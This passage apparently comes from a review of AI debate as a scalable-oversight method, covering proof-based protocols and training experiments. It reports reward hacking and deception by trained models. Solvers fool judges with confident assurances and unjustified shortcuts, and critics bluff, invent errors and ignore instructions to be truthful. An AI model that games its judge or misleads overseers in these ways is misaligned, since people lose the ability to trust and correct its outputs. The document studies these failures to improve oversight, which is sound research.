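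Alice and Bob could debate RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, instead of 9,047. A fast test, such as the Miller-Rabin test, can show them that the number is composite (not prime) without revealing any factor, so both know that Alice is lying. She again cuts the range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one does, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably name the right interval, he could do the same with its ten parts and factor the number after about 300 rounds. If he chooses at random each time, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸.

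The example depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. If Bob had a fast factoring method, he would win every time. Barnes and Christiano also doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding no factor in a few intervals means very little. They offer the example as a simplified version of what happened in the physics debates, where the false arguments had no such obvious weakness.

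In 2025, UK AISI, the government institute that Irving had joined, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The paper lists four requirements for reliably setting the right training goal for a superintelligent system: debate, good human input, training that explores enough strategies, and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen's 2024 post describes an early attempt at a solution. Bob multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the result. He knows the factors, so if the copy claims that an interval is empty when it isn't, he can prove that she is bluffing. The method works only when Bob can make problems that he knows the answer to and that Alice can't tell apart from the real one. It fails for proof-of-work puzzles, which require finding an input that makes a scrambling function give a particular kind of output. Nobody knows how to make a solved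 example of such a puzzle with less computation than it takes to solve one.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, took a different approach, which they had worked out with Piliouras. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He is the estimator, who says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, makes money by showing that his estimates are wrong. Before the first round she answers the main question, Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and a computer draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches her answer, Alice gets a small starting reward. Each round then works like this:

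1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims. Both sides have agreed on the rule that combines the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
4. The computer draws a yes or no for each sub-claim with Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which gives a result for the claim.
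5. If Alice bet "too low", she receives the stake multiplied by (result − p), where p is Bob's probability for the claim and the result counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If she bet "too high", she receives the opposite amount. Bob loses whatever she gains.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round, where the stake is larger by a fixed factor.

In the last round, a person answers the remaining small question, and that answer settles the bet in place of the computer's draw.

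The bets penalize Bob for inconsistency. Suppose he gives a claim 60% and then gives its sub-claims probabilities that together imply 80%. If Alice has bet "too low", she wins 0.4 of the stake 80% of the time and loses 0.6 of it otherwise, so she gains 0.2 of the stake on average. Bob can avoid such losses only by giving estimates that agree with each other from round to round and with human judgement at the end.

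This removes the incentive to hide a flaw. In the example of the 617-digit number and Alice's ten intervals, Bob gives "prime" a probability of 0% and each sub-claim a probability of 90%, assuming that exactly one of the ten is false. (He gives the first 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on down to 0 for the tenth if all the others are true.) Every draw from these probabilities includes one false sub-claim, so the result is always "not prime". That matches his 0%, so Alice wins nothing.

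She now has to pick an interval, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. Nine times out of ten the interval she picks is empty, and Bob's 90% was only ten points too low. If she bets "too low" and the truth about the interval settles the bet, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting "too high" gives the same answer with the signs reversed. If she divides the interval into ten again, Bob puts each part at 99%, and his usual error shrinks to one point. She has also lost the starting reward, which she would have won by truthfully saying "composite".

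Real arguments are less tidy than this, so the proof has to show that a suitable Bob exists for every strategy Alice might use. It starts with a Bob who makes uniform guesses and corrects him whenever Alice has a bet that wins on average. A standard result about gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, limits how many corrections he needs. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure, and training would have to find such a Bob in some other way. The limit on Bob's size grows moderately with the length of the question, but it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. For q = 10, that factor is about a billion.

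### Why small errors must stay small

The same ten estimates cause trouble when Alice is the honest one. Suppose the number is prime, and she says so. A dishonest Bob gives "prime" 0% and each of the ten sub-claims 90%. His estimates are consistent. He is wrong by 100 points about the main claim, but by only ten about each sub-claim, and by only one after another round. By the time a person answers a small question, Bob's error is too small for Alice to win much money from it.

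The growing stakes are there to make up for this, and stability says how fast they have to grow. An argument is ρ-stable if errors in the sub-claims grow by at most a factor of ρ on the way up to the main claim. More precisely, let zᵢ be the answer to sub-claim i and M(z) the answer that the agreed rule gives for the main claim. Then

if P(zᵢ is wrong) ≤ ε for every i, then P(M(z) is wrong) ≤ ρε.

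Alice's ten intervals have ρ = 10, since a 10% error in each can make the main claim always wrong. In a ρ-stable argument, if Bob is wrong by some amount about a claim, he must either contradict himself or be wrong by at least 1/ρ of that amount about one of its sub-claims. An honest Alice picks the sub-claim where his error is largest. The stake is ρ times larger in the next round, so the amount at risk never shrinks, and Bob loses more when he finally has to tell the truth than he gained by lying.

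The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, combines the two halves of this argument. Let d be the number of levels, V Alice's total reward, A(x) her answer to the question x, and L(x) the right answer.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can be honest and expect V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. This may fail on a small fraction of questions.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average reward to V ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. The error η can be as small as desired, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob.

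If Alice is right on 70% of the questions, she can therefore earn at most 70% of the honest reward, plus η, so she does best by being right on nearly all of them.

The first version of this work, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected in a July 2026 version. The original also required more stability, with doubts shrinking from the sub-claims to the main claim. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of a Bob who believes each sub-claim with 90% probability and should then believe the main claim with, say, 95%. In the corrected proof, doubts may grow, as long as the stakes grow by the same factor, but the reward for honesty is smaller. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that reward is 1/4,096, while the stakes in the last round are close to 1, so it would take thousands of training debates to detect it.

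Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is fragile, she still can't gain by lying, but she may be unable to win with the truth. Barnes made this point in a comment on the post. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

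The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever each small judgement has enough independent evidence behind it, because occasional mistakes have little effect on a majority vote over many independent pieces. They don't know whether most real questions have such evidence. The judge would also have to know that the evidence is independent, and can't establish that by asking small questions about each piece. For example, ten studies could each look sound but all be wrong because they reuse the same flawed dataset.

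### Checking a sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob gives no probabilities. In each round, Alice lists her sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too fragile, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one. At the end, a person answers the last question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

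Their example is an AI agent that has carried out a social science project and says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The debaters agree that it is justified if a majority of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support the assumption, and she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to read all 99. If he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she lied about it is at least 17/66, or about one in four.

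If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance of picking out the lie falls to one in 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob points out that one paper could overturn the result, so he doesn't have to find it.

The number that measures fragility is called fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. It turns out to be the same as ρ in the corrected theorem. To compute it, Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights have to add up to at least 1 over every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion. Then

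ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

and Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form one of those sets, so they have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9, which rounds to 4. When some sub-claims matter more than others, they get larger weights and Bob checks them more often.

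Showing that each paper is correct may itself take an argument with many sub-claims, so the debate can go several levels deep. Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at every level, and his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom of d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the effect over five levels, with 99 sub-claims at each.

| Alice's argument at every level | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1,024 |
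| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9,509,900,499 |

Checking the whole argument would mean examining 99⁵ small claims, about 9.5 billion. With ρ = 4, a false conclusion has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing each debate, so about 4,700 debates are enough to expose it with 99% probability. One loss is enough to reject the argument, because an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses. Each debate needs one human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgement in total, but its debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims.

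### What the new protocol gains

The guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, so a trained Alice could still be wrong about a small fraction of them. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers each question. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing it, whatever she does.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that each does best by following the rules honestly, however the other plays. In the earlier protocol, honesty was only the outcome of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. Bob's winning strategy there depended on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, so Brown-Cohen and Irving advised giving Bob several training updates for each of Alice's to let him keep up. Under the new rules, Bob follows a fixed procedure. Li and colleagues expect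 this to make training more stable, but they have not run any experiments.

Honesty has only a small advantage. In the example with 1,024, an honest Alice always wins and a lying one may win 1,023 times out of 1,024, so a model trained on single debates would get very little feedback about its lies. Fewer levels or more stable arguments would increase honesty's advantage.

Bob also has less to do than in ordinary debate, because he only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not whether any of them is true. In that respect the protocol resembles Chen and colleagues' random spot checks, except that Alice breaks down only the claims Bob picks, while Chen's team fix the whole calculation in advance. Working out the weights could still be hard, because in principle Bob has to consider every set of sub-claims that could overturn the conclusion, and 99 sub-claims have 2⁹⁹ possible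 sets. For a majority vote, a single division gives the weights, but a complicated rule might have no such shortcut.

### What fragile arguments cost

Li and colleagues defend the rule against fragile arguments much as Chen's team defend robustness, by pointing out that human judgement is unreliable. Scientists who combine the results of many studies already test for fragility by leaving out each study in turn and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

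But some true claims lose under this rule. A mathematical proof with 99 lemmas fails if any one of them is false, so ρ = 99. Software can fail because of one bug, and a contract because of one clause. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such an argument if it is short enough to write out, but neither method helps if it is too long.

The rule can also reward exaggeration. Suppose that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. An honest Alice says so and loses at once, unless she can find a broader body of evidence. If she falsely lists 16 more papers as supportive, she passes the fragility test, and Bob picks one of the 16 less than a quarter of the time. Even then, in a deep debate, he has to keep finding lies at every level below, so she would win almost every time. But an Alice who gave the wrong answer would have to misdescribe only 17 papers, and she would win nearly as often. On close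 questions like this one, the protocol gives her hardly any incentive to answer correctly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee for an honest Alice applies only when she has a stable argument.

Better rules of the same kind can't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their protocol. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the small questions at the bottom are all different. Then anyone who wants to give the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, for ε below one half, must ask at least

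(1 − 2ε) ρ^d

questions about human judgement. The count includes Bob's own predictions of human answers, and it applies even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. For ρ = 4, five levels and 99% accuracy, the minimum is just over 1,000 questions. The proof finds a small set of bottom-level answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were different, and that a checker with fewer questions would probably never ask about.

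Barnes and Christiano reached much the same view in 2020, without a theorem. They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were either small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive any small number of flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

The lower bound does assume that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could look inside it, as methods for delegating calculations look inside a program. They are less sure about ruling out another way around the bound. In their proof, Bob learns about the small questions only by asking them, but a Bob built from the same model as Alice might recognise some bad steps on sight, as an experienced programmer often knows where to look for a bug. No one has yet designed a protocol that provably takes advantage of this.

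## Does training models by debate stop them from fooling the judge?

In DeepMind's experiments, debate stopped Alice, the model that solves the problems, from fooling the judge, but only after the researchers limited how much Bob, the critic, could write. In early runs without that limit, Bob fooled the judge. Alice stayed accurate when trained against a critic and became less accurate when trained without one. Kenton and colleagues published this work in August 2026. Their 2024 study had not tested debate in training.

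### What goes wrong without an opponent

Reward hacking usually sets in after some real improvement, once the model finds something the judge wrongly rewards. It is hard to study because nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses. To get around this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge a known weakness in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

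They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each answer on its merits. A second added a bonus whenever the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself:

reward = honest score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

In six of eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its honest score stalled or fell. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

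The model found a weakness sooner when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because rewarding those answers reinforced the feature too. This is a problem for ordinary judges, who may like long or confident answers partly because good answers often have those qualities.

The same collapse happens when nobody plants anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that trained on its own evaluations became much better at reasoning, but late in training its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. This remedy needs few true answers, but the tasks that most need oversight often have none.

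### Training Alice and Bob

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-back problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. Each has a single final answer that a program can check. Half of the problems were used for training, and the other half, called the validation set, were used to measure progress. The judge could see everything except the two debaters' private reasoning, so this is the kind of task on which weak judges gained little or nothing from debate in 2024.

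The researchers compared three protocols with a reference:

- **A:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. This is ordinary training on AI feedback.
- **AB:** Bob reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** Alice also replies to Bob's critique.
- **Reference:** Alice works alone, and a program rewards her only if her final answer matches the true one.

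The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. If she won six of the eight, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Only the reference run used true answers in training. The other runs used them only for measurement.

The same model played both roles under different instructions and was trained on both. Alice could give any answer, but Bob was rewarded only when the judge rejected hers. Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit. His private reasoning had no length limit.

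### Two points higher, and no collapse

Alice's accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.63% when she trained alone and at 74.74% when she trained against Bob. The reference run peaked at 77.30%. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of what Alice lost by learning from a weak judge instead of from true answers.

The 45% figure is uncertain because it depends on a single reference run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been 37% or 57%. The other two peaks come from three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

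The difference after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Developers could stop training at the peak if they had the true answers. Otherwise they would see only the reward, which doesn't show when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays safe if they train for too long.

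The researchers measured reward hacking by how well the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. Then

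MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

An invented example shows why they did not just use the judge's accuracy. Suppose that Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right throughout, but learns to make her wrong solutions more convincing:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 70) | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | 12 | 27 |
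| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 81% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The judge's accuracy falls by only nine points, because most of Alice's solutions are right and a judge that accepts nearly all of them is still fairly accurate. The MCC falls by more than half. In the real runs, the MCC declined steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when she trained against Bob.

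The transcripts fit these numbers. When Alice trained alone, she came to rely on an authoritative tone, unjustified shortcuts and text unrelated to the mathematics. One such trick appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one late example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the remaining letters be typed? Alice answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type it after some of the others. Alice ended her solution by repeatedly assuring the judge that it was clear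 and correct. The judge went through her steps, made the same assumption and called her reasoning sound.

When Bob was present, the judge had help at such moments. In an algebra problem about the smallest possible value of an expression, Alice's answer was about 15.86, just below the true minimum of about 15.97. Her answer required a certain equation to have three positive solutions, but she checked only a weaker condition. Bob pointed out in well under 100 words that the equation has only one real solution at the value she used, and the judge ruled against her.

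Some of the stability may come from slower training rather than from Bob. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter, and only about half of the examples taught Alice to solve problems. At that pace, Alice would presumably take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Training her equally slowly without Bob would show how much of the stability remains. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable, or why accuracy levels off below the reference.

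### A weaker judge and a third turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Alice learned to fool this judge faster than the normal one. Both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy were highest in ABA debates, lower in AB debates and lowest with Alice alone. Alice was almost as accurate with the weakened judge and three turns as with the normal judge and two turns. A third turn made no improvement with the normal judge.

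This is the clearest sign in DeepMind's experiments that rounds of argument matter when nothing is hidden from the judge. In 2024, cutting debates from three rounds to one made no difference. The new result fits the original idea of debate, in which a judge who can't solve the problem relies on the debaters to narrow it down.

In transcripts of AB debates with the weakened judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs, including false claims about what Alice had written, and the judge was easily swayed. His valid points were usually that Alice had copied something wrongly. When Alice could reply, she used emphatic language and made accusations of her own. The third turn may therefore have helped partly because Bob no longer had the last word, though the judge also seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics in debates with the extra turn. Kenton and colleagues call the result tentatively positive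 but say that the behaviour Bob and Alice learned in their last turns was not what they had hoped for.

### Debaters told to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. She obeyed at first, sometimes so clumsily that she revealed the deception. Her accuracy started far lower than in the ordinary runs, but over training she stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak. This happened with and without Bob, and the judge again stayed reliable for longer when Bob took part.

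With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to mislead the judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Alice still reached about the same peak accuracy, but the judge became less reliable and Bob kept inventing errors throughout training.

The likely explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. When Alice trained alone against the weakened judge, she did start to fool it, but later than she did with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think she spent the first fifth of training unlearning the instruction, and by then her reward was already high.

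This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a habit of deception acquired in earlier training. Even so, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in September 2026 that debaters instructed to answer wrongly on one topic recovered slowly on that topic, and even more slowly in longer debates.

### When the critic fools the judge

According to the team's blog post, Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without word limits, when Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably result in a fooled judge unless developers restrain the players.

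Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Under these limits he learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, which won him an occasional vote but rarely a majority.

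Instructions had little effect on Bob. In most runs, his prompt told him that his duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as in a run whose prompt told him to argue against Alice. His reward went up only when Alice's went down, so training pushed him to oppose her despite his instructions.

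The blog post suggests that Bob's advantage may be debate working as intended. He reads Alice's solution before writing his attack, so she has to produce a solution that survives whatever he thinks of. An unfair critic does no harm if her first answer, the only part that DeepMind keeps, improves. But the post also says that a limit on Bob may stop him from explaining a real flaw. In the proofs, Bob only has to name a faulty line, because the judge can reliably see what is wrong with it. A subtle error in a real solution may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge who is worse at mathematics than either debater.

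Choosing the limit would also be harder in practice. DeepMind could see Alice's accuracy collapse because it had the correct answers. A developer without those answers might still notice that Bob was winning nearly every debate, but would have no direct way to tell whether a new limit had fixed the problem or only hidden it.

Debate rules backed by a proof can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play a prover–estimator game, in which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that are best in theory and those that training by small updates reaches.

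### Persuading the judge of the truth

Bob's reward stopped rising early in training, so the researchers tested whether Bob could do better. They froze Alice and trained Bob in two ways, both using the true answers. In the first, Bob only had to say whether Alice's solution was right, and learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, Bob earned reward for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, by either defending or refuting Alice's solution, and improved only slowly.

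Learning to recognise the truth was therefore much easier for Bob than learning to convey it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's signal may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too firmly to its first impression. This fits the 2024 transcripts, in which judges often ignored a sound objection. A judge that does this limits how much a better critic can achieve, which may be one reason debate training fell short of the reference.

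Some of the difficulty comes from the task, which asks the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, not whether her reasoning is. If Bob exposes a bad step, the answer may still be right by luck, and the judge would have to solve the problem to find out, which is the work debate is meant to avoid. Rejecting any solution with a serious flaw would suit debate better, but a program can't check reasoning as easily as it checks a number.

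The team also tried two ways of reducing reward hacking without a critic, and both did worse than training Alice in the ordinary way:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. Alice learned to fool it even faster, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** Alice had to write her solution as a series of short steps, which should have been easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

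In preliminary debate runs, allowing draws or using a fixed critic that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than training Alice alone.

Another experiment helps explain why it is so hard to stop models from fooling the judge. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the models that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. The gap was far smaller for models that learned from the judge. Mathematical skill has to be learned partly problem by problem, but a trick that fools the judge probably works on any problem. Kenton and colleagues warn that a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect how a model behaves on all the others.

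### Where other training experiments disagree

In the main earlier attempt to train debaters, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts. It was far more capable than the debaters, and was "weak" only because it couldn't read the story.

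The model debated against itself, wrote two versions of each speech, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. Judges were four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before this training. Training a consultant the same way brought no such improvement. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

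| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Consultants never see each other's arguments, so the last two rows differ mainly in whether the two sides could answer each other. Rebuttal therefore added about two points at most. Most of the gain came from the judge seeing evidence for both sides, much as in the earlier hidden-text experiments.

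Both these results and DeepMind's suggest that training against an opponent discourages superficial persuasion, but the two studies measured different things. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side and measured the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose her answer and measured whether she was right. Bob had no story to quote from in that study, so he had to find an actual mistake.

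The closest match to DeepMind's experiment is a concurrent project by Wells, Velja and colleagues. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, using the open model Qwen3-30B. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with harsh, spurious criticism, and reward hacking got worse over training.

A solver can improve even as its judge becomes less accurate, because training only requires that right solutions receive more reward than wrong ones. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of the right solutions and 90% of the wrong ones, a right solution still receives three times as much reward on average. But if the critic becomes so dominant that the judge rejects both at the same rate, the solver learns nothing. This may be what happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

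Kenton and colleagues offer a different reason for the contrast. The other project used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve. They think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, in which case some of the improvement may have come from relearning familiar mathematics in less space. DeepMind's model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The two teams also used different models and judges, so it isn't yet clear which difference mattered most. DeepMind's word limits are an obvious candidate, although its critic fooled the judge in much the same way without them.

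A third disagreement is over whether the critic needs training at all. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to a model and cost about $500. They then imitated training by favouring the solutions that did best with the judge. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (50), the best of n random draws is the solution with rank r with probability

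(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers could strengthen the solver and the critic separately this way, which is difficult in real training.

The researchers tested 28 questions from programming contests, formal proofs and visual puzzles. When they selected solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy on the programming questions fell as the judge became more convinced. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal.

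One of the published critiques shows that a critique can persuade the judge even when it contains an error. A program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. An ordinary critique found no case where the formula failed and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique found a case where the program gives 6 and reduced the judge's confidence to zero, but it gave the correct value as 4 when it is actually 5.

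Arcadia Alignment's result conflicts with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. It also conflicts with *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026), which trained a generator and a critic together to write factual text and code and found that a critic that learns works better than a fixed one.

The method probably explains much of the difference. Choosing among 50 solutions can favour a trick only if one of them already contains it, and the solver can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. In real training, a solver can develop new tricks and reuse them, and one that meets the same fixed critic thousands of times can learn what that critic misses. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that their method can't capture this, and that their questions may have been too easy to need a stronger critic. They also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to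 save money, so critics often raised false objections before finding a real one, which probably made the judge distrust them. DeepMind's evidence against fixed critics comes from preliminary runs on one kind of mathematics problem. A direct test would train the same solver against a fixed critic and a learning one, for long enough that the solver starts to beat the fixed critic without getting more answers right.

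## When does debate help a judge, and do AI judges stand in for people?

Bob's critique can improve Alice in training only if it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. In DeepMind's 2024 study, when judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate significantly helped only one of the four judges. Other groups have since repeated the test with newer models, and some have used people as judges.

### A critic that knows better than the judge

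In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied which judges benefit from debate. The judge had access to all the information. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples of grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic, played by the same model, decided whether it agreed, and the two exchanged arguments for two rounds. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

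They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the MCC formula, and the score for right solutions is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The score for wrong solutions works the same way. The same researchers later added mathematics problems, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, which gives these scores:

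| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
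| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. It also helped in four rows against the tougher "solution only" comparison, where the judge sees no arguments. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. All three judges did worse on mathematics after hearing the proposer defend itself in consultancy, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy there came from avoiding that harm.

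Debate helped mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained on code and puzzles, the judge accepted a share of wrong solutions 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely changed. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, since accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. The size of the gain is less certain, because a simpler judge prompt cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair on code.

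Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the other two, gpt-oss and the small Qwen models on code, the critic was no better than the judge. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability alone did not predict success.

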